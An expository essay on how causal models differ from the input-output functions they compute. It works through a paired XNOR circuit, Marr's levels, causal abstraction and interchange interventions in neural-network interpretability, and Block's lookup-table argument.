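# Causal models and the functions they compute: what the graph says that input-output behaviour does not

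## What a function is and what a causal model is

A function assigns one output to each input. A causal model describes how a system gets from input to output: which variables it has, what values each can take, and what rule sets each one's value from the others. Anyone who has the causal model can work out the function, but the reverse does not hold, because systems with quite different workings can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The distinction comes from logic and the philosophy of science, and it now matters in practice in the study of artificial neural networks, where researchers can observe a network's output for any input they try but have a much harder time working out the steps that produce it.

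A circuit of three logic gates is enough to show the difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it as an elementary example of a computation with a causal structure. Four inputs, A1 to A4, each take the value 0 or 1. One gate compares A1 with A2 and puts out 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ; B1 stands for its output. Another gate compares A3 with A4 in the same way and puts out B2. The last gate compares B1 with B2, and its output, C, is the output of the whole circuit. (Engineers call a gate of this kind an XNOR gate.) In this paired circuit, then, C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does, and 0 when only one pair matches. Four binary inputs make sixteen cases:

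| A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

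The table completely describes the circuit's behaviour because it gives the output for every possible input. It is one of 2^16 = 65,536 possible tables of this size. But it does not include B1 and B2 or show how the inputs are paired. C is 1 in exactly the eight rows with an even number of 1s among the inputs, regardless of which inputs are 1, so swapping the labels of A2 and A3 only reorders the rows. Someone who had only the table would have no reason to think that A1 is paired with A2 rather than with A3, or that the circuit compares anything at all, since a device that counted the 1s and checked whether the count was even would produce the same table.

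### Functions and procedures

In set theory, a function is a set of ordered input-output pairs in which no input occurs with two different outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains that two functions are therefore the same exactly when they assign the same values to the same inputs. Logicians call this the extensional sense of "function". In this sense, the paired circuit's function is a set of sixteen pairs, including ((0,0,0,0), 1) and ((0,0,0,1), 0), and the table above is one way to write this set down.

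The other sense treats a function as a rule for getting from the input to the output. The lambda calculus, a notation from mathematical logic for defining and applying functions, uses this sense. The encyclopedia's example has two rules, one that adds 1 to the input and one that adds 2 and then subtracts 1. They give the same result for every number, so they are extensionally the same function, but they are different rules because the second computes an extra number along the way. One cannot prove the two rules equal in the basic calculus, but logicians can add a law that makes the proof possible. This suggests that the choice between the two senses depends on what one wants to keep track of. From here on, "function" means the set of input-output pairs and "procedure" means the rule.

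Many logicians call the rule-based sense "intensional". Philosophers of language use the word differently. For them, two descriptions have the same intension if they agree in every possible situation. "The highest mountain on Earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both pick out Everest, but they would pick out different mountains if one outside the Himalayas had grown taller than Everest. By that standard, the two rules for adding 1 have the same intension, because arithmetic is the same in every situation. The logicians' sense is the relevant one for causal models.

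For a small circuit, checking whether two procedures compute the same function takes only sixteen comparisons. If the procedures accept any number, it is impossible to check every input, and there is no general method for telling from the procedures themselves whether they compute the same function.

The best-known version of this contrast in the sciences of the mind comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register. The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. Facts about this mapping hold however one writes the numbers or carries out the sum. For instance, the order of the two numbers makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing. To make a machine that adds, somebody has to choose a representation, such as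 Arabic or binary numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, and then build the machine. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the register.

Marr called the three levels computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. He thought the three levels were only loosely connected. Even when the representation is fixed, there are often several algorithms for the same process, which may differ in speed, in tolerance of errors in the data, and in whether they are serial or parallel.

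The extensional function is only part of Marr's top level. He also wanted that level to explain why the device computes this mapping and no other. In the shop, buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should affect the total. These requirements pick out addition, but the set of input-output pairs does not include them. A causal model corresponds roughly to the algorithm in Marr's middle level.

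Marr also treated the choice of algorithm as an empirical question in his work with Tomaso Poggio on stereo vision, the matching of the left eye's image to the right eye's. They proposed two algorithms that served the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the later algorithm, not the earlier one. Such experiments can distinguish algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Strictly speaking, two algorithms that fail on different inputs compute different functions, which coincide only where both algorithms work. The harder case is a pair of procedures that agree on every input, which a record of inputs and outputs can't tell apart.

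### The parts of a causal model

To compare procedures one needs an exact way of writing them down. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a paper that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, define a deterministic causal model by three ingredients:

- a set of variables;
- for each variable, a non-empty set of values that it can take (its value domain);
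- for each variable, a mechanism, which takes in the values of all the variables in the model and returns a value for that one.

"Deterministic" means that the mechanisms involve no randomness. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the neural networks they want to analyse are also deterministic.

A mechanism is a function in the extensional sense, so a causal model describes a procedure only down to the level of its variables. Two XNOR gates with different arrangements of transistors have the same mechanism unless the model includes variables for the transistors. Likewise, if each of the two rules for adding 1 is modelled as a single mechanism that turns X into Y, the mechanisms are identical, because they give the same Y for every X. To record the difference, the model of the longer rule needs an intermediate variable for X + 2.

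People usually draw causal models as graphs with arrows. The definition contains no graph, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the mechanisms already determine where the arrows go. Each mechanism formally takes every variable as input, but its result may depend on only a few of them, and those are the parents. Y is a parent of X if, for some setting z of all the other variables, changing Y from some value y to another value y′ changes the result of X's mechanism F_X, so that F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′). An arrow runs from each parent to its child. Geiger, Harding and Icard define each mechanism as a function of a set of parents from the start, and read an arrow in the same way, to mean that a change to the parent can, in some context, bring about a change to the child.

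A variable is a parent if changing it alters the result in at least one context, meaning one setting of the other inputs. For example, an OR gate returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When one input is already 1, the other makes no difference, but it is still a parent because it makes a difference when the first input is 0. A variable can also appear in the formula for a mechanism without being a parent. If someone wrote B1's rule as "1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0, plus zero times A3", there would be no arrow from A3 to B1, since no change to A3 could alter the result.

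The arrows depend on the values each variable can take as well as on the formulas. In a two-variable example from Geiger and colleagues, X can be any whole number from 0 to 9, and Y is True if X is greater than 5 and False otherwise. X is a parent of Y because changing X from 5 to 6 changes Y. If X could only take the values 0 to 5, the same formula would always return False, so there would be no arrow from X to Y.

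### The paired circuit as a causal model

The whole paired circuit fits in a short table, where a statement in square brackets has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

| Variable | Value domain | Mechanism | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0 or 1 | always 0 | none |
| B1 | 0 or 1 | [A1 = A2] | A1, A2 |
| B2 | 0 or 1 | [A3 = A4] | A3, A4 |
| C | 0 or 1 | [B1 = B2] | B1, B2 |

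A1 to A4 are the input variables, which depend on nothing else in the model. C is the output variable, on which nothing else depends. B1 and B2 are the intermediate variables between the inputs and the output.

It may seem odd that the inputs always have the value 0. The definition demands a mechanism for every variable, and an input has no parents from which to get a value, so its mechanism has to be a constant. The constant serves only as a placeholder. To run the circuit on another input one overwrites the constants, and overwriting a mechanism with a constant is what Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. Giving the circuit an input is thus the most ordinary case of an operation that works equally well on B1, B2 or C. (Other changes to a model are possible, such as turning B2's gate into an AND gate, but hard interventions are enough for now.)

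For the input A1 = 1, A2 = 1, A3 = 0, A4 = 1, A1 and A2 are equal, so B1 is 1. A3 and A4 differ, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0, which agrees with the truth table.

If we keep the same input but hold B2 at 1, the constant 1 replaces the test [A3 = A4] as B2's mechanism. The arrows from A3 and A4 to B2 disappear, because A3 and A4 can no longer affect B2. A3 and A4 stay at 0 and 1, because intervening on a variable does not affect its parents. B1 is still 1, and C's mechanism, which is unchanged, now compares 1 with 1.

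| Run | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With B2 held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two runs have the same inputs but different outputs. Over all sixteen inputs, holding B2 at 1 changes C only in the eight cases where A3 and A4 differ. The altered circuit computes a simpler function, which is 1 when A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise.

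No input could have produced the second run, because in ordinary operation B2 is never 1 when A3 and A4 differ. The seven variables have 2^7 = 128 conceivable combinations of values, and the sixteen inputs produce only sixteen of them. The truth table lists those sixteen but omits the values of B1 and B2. The mechanisms also determine what happens in the remaining combinations, whichever of the seven variables one holds fixed.

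Geiger and colleagues have a version of the same circuit in which each input is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the intermediate and output variables are True or False. Suppose the first pair is two pentagons and the second is a triangle and a square. Only one pair matches, so the output is False. If we hold the first comparison at False even though the pentagons match, the output becomes True, because both comparisons are now False. This model has the same arrows as the paired circuit, but its value domains are different, so it computes a different function, with a table of 3^4 = 81 rows. The arrows of a graph, without the mechanisms and value domains, do not determine what a model computes.

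### Getting the function out of the model

We can compute the truth table from the causal model by a fixed routine. We set the four inputs by intervention, then follow the arrows forward, computing each variable once its parents have values. We record the inputs and the value of C, and discard the values of B1 and B2. Doing this for each of the sixteen input settings gives the full table. More formally, let M be the model and M_a the same model with its inputs set to a. A solution of M_a is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every mechanism at once. The function maps a to the value of C in the solution of M_a.

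For this to yield a function, each input must have exactly one solution, which the absence of loops among the arrows guarantees. A model with loops may have no solution or more than one. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which X is 6 if Y is True and 0 if Y is False, while Y is True if X is at most 5. If Y is True, then X is 6, which makes Y False; if Y is False, then X is 0, which makes Y True, so there is no solution. Changing Y's rule to "True if X is greater than 5" gives two solutions, X = 6 with Y True and X = 0 with Y False. The circuits and most of the networks that matter here have no loops.

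The routine loses information in its last step, when it discards the intermediate variables. That step cannot be reversed, because a different circuit could have produced the same table.

Geiger, Harding and Icard count a formalism as a computational model only if it has some causal reading, meaning a division into variables and a notion of intervening on them. Turing machines, the idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, easily meet this requirement. Each cell of the tape at each moment is a variable, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol and blocks the machine from rewriting it. Recursive functions are the functions on whole numbers that logicians build from a few simple ones, such as adding 1, by combining and repeating them. They coincide with the functions that Turing machines can compute. In a footnote, Geiger, Harding and Icard say that recursive functions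 are a mathematical way of capturing the computable functions extensionally, and are not computational models in the relevant sense.

That seems right about recursive functions as members of a class, where each is just a set of pairs. It is less obviously right about the definitions logicians use to build them. Defining addition as repeated adding of 1 involves intermediate results, and one could treat these as variables and ask what would follow if one of them were different. But doing so adds a causal reading, and so moves from the function to a procedure for computing it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also don't draw a sharp boundary around what counts as a computational model, so a borderline case is only a small problem for their account.

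### A neural network is a causal model

An ordinary feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops, is a causal model under this definition. The variables are the neurons, and their values are real numbers. The mechanism of a neuron multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with thirteen neurons, whose weights they chose by hand to do the paired circuit's task. The weights from the four inputs to its first hidden neuron are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so that neuron's value is ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 are the first two inputs. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1) its value is 0. The neuron has only two parents, because the zero weights keep the other two inputs from affecting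 it. A network that has learned its weights from data usually has few weights that are exactly zero, so nearly every neuron is a parent of nearly every neuron in the next layer, and we learn very little from its graph.

So anyone who has the weights already has a complete and correct causal model of the network. Geiger and colleagues agree that, in an obvious sense, we know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. Researchers can also measure every neuron and set it to any value. Neuroscientists have nothing close to that access to a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what work would remain if neuroscientists had it, and side with a long line of authors who think most of the understanding would still be missing. Marr similarly remarked that someone who recorded from single elements inside a computer would be unlikely to discern what a given element was doing.

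Interpretability researchers want a smaller causal model that is true of the network and whose variables, like B1 and B2, mean something to a person. Geiger and colleagues ask under what conditions a transparent algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the network's opaque details. They place this work at Marr's algorithmic level, between the weights and the input-output function.

The field is called mechanistic interpretability, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word "mechanistic" back to causal mechanisms in much the sense defined above. Under the narrowest technical definition they found, the field looks for causal mechanisms, at the level of a network's intermediate representations, that explain how the network gets from input to output. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, however thorough, and work that only correlates a neuron's activity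 with some property of the input. As an example of what qualifies, they describe a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", which is partly explained by a set of components that locate an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came after it. They also report that many researchers now apply the name to any inspection of a network's insides, and that current work under it rarely mentions causality.

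Users of a network encounter its function, but the LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives prediction as a reason to study the procedure too. Researchers try to understand the intensional properties of a network's algorithm, and can then use them to predict its extensional ones. If the mechanisms show that a network adds its two inputs, researchers can predict its output for numbers nobody has tried. The paired circuit's mechanism isn't needed for prediction, because its table has only sixteen rows and they are all known. But the table for a network with a hundred binary inputs has about 10^30 rows, and its users will only ever see a tiny part of it. For a network that does the paired circuit's task, researchers would need to find out whether some part of it carries the value of [A1 = A2], and whether the later layers use that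 value as the last gate uses B1.

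## Different causal models that compute the same function

The paired circuit is one of many causal models with its truth table. The others can have different arrows, mechanisms, or values for the intermediate variables, or more or fewer variables. So researchers who know only that a network does the task correctly don't know whether to look for B1 and B2 inside it.

### Different parents

Suppose we rewire the circuit so that B1 compares A1 with A3 and B2 compares A2 with A4, and we leave C's gate unchanged. Two of the six arrows have moved, with A2 now feeding B2 and A3 feeding B1, but all sixteen rows of the truth table stay the same.

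A little arithmetic shows why. If x and y are 0 or 1, then [x = y] is the remainder that 1 + x + y leaves on division by 2. (For 0 and 0 the sum is 1, for 0 and 1 it is 2, and for 1 and 1 it is 3.) Keeping only remainders, the original circuit computes

C = 1 + B1 + B2 = 1 + (1 + A1 + A2) + (1 + A3 + A4) = 1 + A1 + A2 + A3 + A4,

where the last step replaces 3 by 1 because both are odd. That is the even-number rule already visible in the truth table, and since the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, the second pairing follows it too.

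The intermediate values can be completely different. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both comparisons in the original circuit are 1, since each pair matches. In the rewired circuit both are 0, but C is 1 in both circuits.

There are three ways to split four inputs into pairs, and all three give the same truth table. So do chains, in which one gate compares two inputs, the next compares the result with a third input, and the last compares that result with the fourth. There are twelve such chains, which makes fifteen equivalent arrangements of three equality gates. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit with this table. One of its intermediate variables compares A1 with A2 but has no effect on the output, while the other takes in all four inputs and computes the answer, which C copies. They show that one can recode this circuit into the original, which leaves open whether the two are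 the same model in different notation.

The same difficulty comes up with real networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. They then wrote down seven causal models of how it might do so, each with a single intermediate variable P:

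- in three of them P holds one of the numbers, and the output adds the other two to it;
- in three more P holds the sum of two numbers (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), and the output adds the remaining one;
- in the last P holds the whole sum, and the output copies it.

All seven models give the same answer for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. The trained network gets every sum right, so its answers fit all seven equally well. To compare the models, Pîslar and colleagues had to intervene on the network's internal activity.

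### Different value domains

We can also keep the arrows of the paired circuit and change the values the intermediate variables can take. Let B1 be A1 + A2 and B2 be A3 + A4, so that each can be 0, 1 or 2, and let C be 1 if B1 + B2 is even and 0 otherwise. C is again 1 when an even number of inputs are 1, so the function is the same. The mechanisms have to change too, because an equality gate outputs only 0 or 1.

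B1 carries more information in this sum-valued circuit than in the paired circuit. Here B1 is 2 when A1 and A2 are both 1, and 0 when they are both 0, whereas in the paired circuit it is 1 in both cases. C does not use the extra information, because replacing a 0 with a 2 never changes whether the sum is even. If we treat 0 and 2 as a single value, "the inputs match", and 1 as "the inputs differ", we get the paired circuit back. Geiger and colleagues call this operation a value merge.

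They connect it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. In the same way, "B1 was 2" explains the output more specifically than it needs to. That is a reason to prefer the paired circuit when explaining C, but it doesn't show that a given device works that way. A device that stores the sum differs from one that stores only whether the inputs match, and another part added later could use the difference.

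### Different mechanisms

Two models can differ even when they have the same variables, value domains and arrows. For example, suppose B and B′ both copy a single binary input A. C could be B AND B′ in one model and B OR B′ in the other.

| A | B | B′ | B AND B′ | B OR B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no such input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no such input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

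The function's truth table has two rows, and in both models C equals A. The AND gate and the OR gate give different outputs only when B and B′ differ, and no input makes them differ. To tell the models apart, someone would have to set B or B′ directly.

The first two rows are also compatible with C copying only B or only B′, and each of those models lacks one of the arrows into C. So the function does not determine which arrows there are, even though we have fixed the variables and their values.

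This freedom exists because the model has a redundant part. In the paired circuit, all four combinations of B1 and B2 occur on some input, so the truth table fully determines C's mechanism once we know how B1 and B2 work. Only four models with the paired circuit's arrows and two-valued variables have its truth table. B1 and B2 must each separate matching pairs from non-matching ones, but each may use 1 for either a match or a mismatch. C's mechanism follows from those two choices, so the four models differ only in how they label the values. Most of the ambiguity in this example therefore comes from not knowing the arrows or the value domains.

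### Fewer variables, or more

The simplest model leaves out B1 and B2. A1 to A4 are all parents of C, and C's mechanism is the sixteen-row table. Geiger and colleagues use the term "marginalization" for removing variables and connecting their parents directly to their children. Marginalizing B1 and B2 out of either pairing gives this same five-variable model.

A causal model without internal structure is a correct model of every circuit with the same truth table, so it doesn't explain how any of them works. Pîslar and colleagues call such a model a trivially faithful hypothesis about a network. Saying that a device works by lookup is a much stronger claim, because it means that the device stores the rows of the table and retrieves the one that matches its input.

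The philosopher Ned Block uses such a device in a well-known argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who store in advance one sensible reply to every opening remark the judge could make, another to everything the judge could say next, and so on to the end of the hour. During the test, the machine only has to find its place in this tree of conversations and print the stored reply.

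Block concluded that the machine would converse sensibly and yet have "the intelligence of a toaster". If so, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view Block called psychologism. He claimed only that some ways of producing the behaviour, including lookup, rule intelligence out. Martians might behave just like us while their minds worked on different principles, and Block thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that.

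One objection is that, by this reasoning, any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block replied that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would work out its own answers, whereas some programmer thought of every clever pun the lookup machine produces. He compared the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that the man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant.

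McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks the argument in two ways, one of which is about size. He estimates that a judge limited mostly to the 10,000 most common English words and to 500 characters per message could still send about 10^367 possible messages at a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10^185 in the smallest units that physicists use. Block had already granted that the machine might be physically impossible, and his argument needs only that it is conceivable.

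The more interesting objection is that programmers might not have to think of the table's replies in advance. If a program modelled a human mind, automatic rewriting could in principle turn it into a table with exactly the same replies. McDermott regards the table as an optimized version of the program and argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the program.

The rewriting gives a cleaner case of two models with one function than Block's own, since Block admitted that he hadn't quite shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses. But it guarantees only that the replies stay the same. The table lacks the program's intermediate variables, and McDermott's conclusion follows only if nothing essential to a mind was lost with them, which Block would deny. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument on other grounds, and holds in *Behaviorism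 and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Causal models show how the table and the program differ, but they can't settle who is right about intelligence.

A full lookup table is rarely practical. For four inputs it has sixteen rows, while the three gates of the paired circuit have four rows each, or twelve in total. For a hundred binary inputs the full table is far too big to store, but 99 equality gates with 396 rows in total can check whether the number of 1s is even.

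We can also add variables without limit. If we put two NOT gates in a row between B1 and C, they cancel out, so the model has two more variables but the same truth table. Pîslar and colleagues remark that there are infinitely many algorithms for any task, because one can always add useless steps. Researchers can't list every candidate and eliminate them one by one, so they have to start from hypotheses they find plausible.

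### How sameness depends on the inputs

The two pairings give the same output because the inputs are binary. If each input can instead be 1, 2 or 3, and the equality tests stay the same, the outputs can differ. On the input (1, 1, 2, 3), the original pairing has one match (1 and 1) and one mismatch (2 and 3), so its output is False. The second pairing compares 1 with 2 and 1 with 3. Neither pair matches, so the two comparisons have the same result and the output is True.

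The sum-valued circuit also runs on these inputs if we let B1 and B2 take values from 2 to 6, and it then computes a third function.

| Input | A1 with A2, A3 with A4 | A1 with A3, A2 with A4 | Sum is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | True | True | True |
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | False | False | False |
| (1, 1, 2, 3) | False | True | False |
| (1, 3, 1, 1) | False | False | True |

So whether two models compute the same function depends on which inputs count. The two pairings disagree on 24 of the 81 possible inputs, and each of those 24 contains all three values. Someone who tested only the 45 inputs with at most two different values would find perfect agreement, and might wrongly conclude that the models are equivalent on the whole domain.

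A wider range of inputs doesn't always help, though. Adding X and Y first gives the same total as adding Y and Z first, so no choice of numbers will distinguish those two models of GPT-2. No input distinguishes the AND and OR models either, because B and B′ are copies of the same thing.

### One graph, many functions

So far the function has stayed the same while the model changed. We can just as easily change the function while keeping the same graph. If we replace the equality gate at C with an AND gate, every arrow stays where it was. But C is now 1 only when both pairs match, so it is 1 in four rows of the table instead of eight.

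Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. In one scenario either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. The graph is the same in both scenarios, with an arrow from each match to the fire, and only the equation for the fire differs. If one arsonist had not dropped a match, the forest would still have burned in the first scenario but not in the second.

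If all seven variables in the paired circuit are binary, we can count the functions its graph allows. Of the sixteen possible mechanisms for a variable with two binary parents, ten depend on both. With ten choices each for B1, B2 and C, there are 1,000 models with these arrows. Each function is computed by four of them, because we can swap the meanings of 0 and 1 at B1, at B2, at both or at neither, and adjust C to match. The graph therefore allows 250 of the 65,536 possible truth tables, which rules out more than 99 per cent of them but does not determine the function.

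Even this much depends on the value domains. If B1 and B2 can each take four values, B1 can record the exact values of A1 and A2, and B2 can do the same for A3 and A4, so C can compute any table in which both pairs affect the output. The other 30 tables fit as well. If the output must not depend on the first pair, for instance, B1 can leave one of its four values unused, and C can be defined so that B1 affects it only at that value. The arrow from B1 to C is still there, although no input reveals its effect. The same six arrows are therefore compatible with all 65,536 functions.

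Biologists face a similar problem with Boolean networks, which are sets of on-off variables that update one another in steps and often serve as models of genes. *Isomorphic Boolean networks and dense interaction graphs* (2021) reports that researchers studying genes often have a good approximation of the graph of influences but not of the actual dynamics. What they can infer about the dynamics from the graph alone is therefore a practical question. According to *Simple dynamics on graphs* (2015), when the variables can take more than two values, the graph alone is never enough to show that a system's dynamics is not simple.

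Inferring a network from its behaviour is also unreliable. Delaplace (2014), in *Analogous Dynamics of Boolean Network*, points out that networks with different definitions can have such similar dynamics that observation can't distinguish them. For example, consider two networks with two variables each. In the first, one variable takes the previous value of the other, which is always reset to 0, so the graph has one arrow. In the second, both variables become 1 if their previous values differed and 0 if they were equal, so each variable influences both itself and the other, and the graph has four arrows. In both networks, two of the four states lead to a third, the third leads to the fourth, and the fourth leads to itself, so the dynamics are the same except for the names of the states.

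Neither the bare graph nor the function determines the other. The two pairings compute the same function with different arrows, while the AND gate at C gives a different function with the same arrows. The claim that a causal graph contains more than the input-output behaviour is true only of the graph together with its mechanisms and value domains.

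## What interventions show that inputs and outputs cannot

A causal model, with its mechanisms and value domains, determines what would happen under every hard intervention. In the paired circuit, we can leave each of the seven variables alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 interventions, including the one that leaves everything alone. The truth table covers only the sixteen that set all four inputs and leave B1, B2 and C alone, and it gives only the value of C for each.

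The argument that a causal model contains strictly more information than the function it computes has three premises:

1. An acyclic model, meaning one whose arrows form no loops, has exactly one solution under each hard intervention, so it fixes a response to every one of them.
2. Setting the inputs is a hard intervention. The input-output function is the model's response to interventions of this kind, with every variable except the output ignored.
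3. Two models can agree on that part of the response and differ on the rest.

If the function is one part of a model's full response, the model determines the function. The reverse is not true if two models can share that part and differ in the rest of their responses.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions, but premise 3 needs an example. The paired circuit and the rewired version, in which B1 compares A1 with A3 and B2 compares A2 with A4, both output 0 on the input (0,0,1,0). If we hold B1 at 1, C is still 0 in the paired circuit, because A3 and A4 differ and so B2 is 0. In the rewired circuit C becomes 1, because A2 and A4 are equal and so B2 is 1.

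### Copying a value from one run into another

Holding B1 at 1 is easy on paper, where we have decided that 1 stands for a match. Researchers who study a neural network don't know in advance which pattern of activity would stand for a match. They can get around this by letting the network produce the pattern itself. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source, and has three steps:

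1. Run the model on the source and record the value of a chosen variable.
2. Run the model on the base while holding that variable at the recorded value.
3. Read the output.

Let x be the value of the variable X in the solution of M_s, the model with its inputs set to the source s. The result is the model's output when its inputs are set to the base b and X is set to x. Geiger and colleagues' definition also allows several variables, each with its own source. They treat "activation patching", a common name in work on language models, as a synonym, although some researchers also use that name for other ways of changing a network's activity.

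Copying a variable's value from a source works even if we don't know how the variable encodes its information. Suppose B1 used 1 for a mismatch instead of a match, and C's gate were adjusted to suit. Holding B1 at 1 would then have the opposite effect, but copying B1 from a source would have the same effect as before.

Suppose the base is (0,0,0,0), the source is (1,1,0,0), and we copy B1.

| | Original circuit | Rewired circuit |
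|---|---|---|
| What B1 compares | A1 with A2 | A1 with A3 |
| B1 on the source | 1 | 0 |
| B1 on the base | 1 | 1 |
| B2 on the base | 1 | 1 |
| C on the base, ordinary run | 1 | 1 |
| C on the base, with B1 copied from the source | 1 | 0 |

B1 depends on only two of the inputs, so copying it from the source has the same effect on C as copying those two inputs. In the original circuit, C takes the value it would have for the input (1,1,0,0), with A1 and A2 from the source and the rest from the base. In the rewired circuit, it takes the value it would have for (1,0,0,0), with A1 and A3 from the source. Only the second input has an odd number of 1s, so the two circuits give different outputs. They do so for exactly half of the 256 ways to choose a base and a source.

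The circuits never differ when the base and the source are the same, because the copied value is the one B1 would have had anyway. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy, a score computed from such runs, reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy in this case.

LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's outputs, is designed to use only ordinary runs. It fits a simpler model to the original model's behaviour on nearby inputs, so it gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour. Its proponents count this as an advantage because the method works on any model, whatever its internal structure. But Geiger and colleagues conclude that methods like LIME reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

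Interchange interventions also distinguish between the models in which B and B′ both copy one input A. Let A be 0 in the base and 1 in the source. If we copy only B from the source, B is 1 and B′ is 0, so C outputs 0 if it is an AND gate and 1 if it is an OR gate. With a second run that copies only B′, we can distinguish all four models that fit the two-row truth table.

| Rule for C | Output when we copy only B | Output when we copy only B′ |
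|---|---|---|
| B AND B′ | 0 | 0 |
| B OR B′ | 1 | 1 |
| same as B | 1 | 0 |
| same as B′ | 0 | 1 |

### Why it isn't enough to watch the intermediate variables

The truth table leaves out B1 and B2. We can read their values on ordinary inputs without changing anything, and this gives us more information than the truth table does. It distinguishes the original circuit from the rewired one, because B1 has different values in the two circuits on an input such as (1,1,0,0).

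But it leaves other possibilities open. Consider a circuit in which B1 and B2 work as usual but have no effect on anything, while C checks directly whether the number of 1s among the four inputs is even. On each of the sixteen inputs, all seven variables have the same values as in the paired circuit. To tell the circuits apart, we have to intervene. If we hold B2 at 1 on the input (1,1,0,1), C changes from 0 to 1 in the paired circuit and stays at 0 in the other.

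If we already knew the arrows of the paired circuit, we could work out what each gate computes by observing the variables without intervening. The four inputs (0,0,0,0), (0,1,1,1), (1,0,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) together take each of the three gates through all four rows of its truth table. So in this circuit we need interventions only to find out which variables affect which. For the AND and OR models, we need interventions even if we know the arrows.

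Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for part of a system to represent something. For B2 to represent that A3 and A4 are the same, it must carry information about whether they are, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for B2 to be wrong. Observation can establish only the first condition, which B2 also meets in the circuit where it has no effect. In the paired circuit, forcing B2 to 0 when A3 and A4 are equal makes the output wrong, which is evidence that the circuit uses B2 and that B2 can misrepresent.

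### Recovering every mechanism

With enough interventions, we can recover an acyclic model completely if we know its variables and their possible values, there are finitely many of both, and we can read every variable.

To prove this, we pick a variable X, hold all the other variables at some setting z, and leave X alone. X's mechanism is unchanged and, because the model is acyclic, X does not depend on itself. Its value is therefore F_X(z), the value its mechanism returns for z. Doing this for every possible z gives the whole of F_X, and repeating the procedure for each variable gives all the mechanisms. The mechanisms determine the parents, so finding the parents requires no further experiments.

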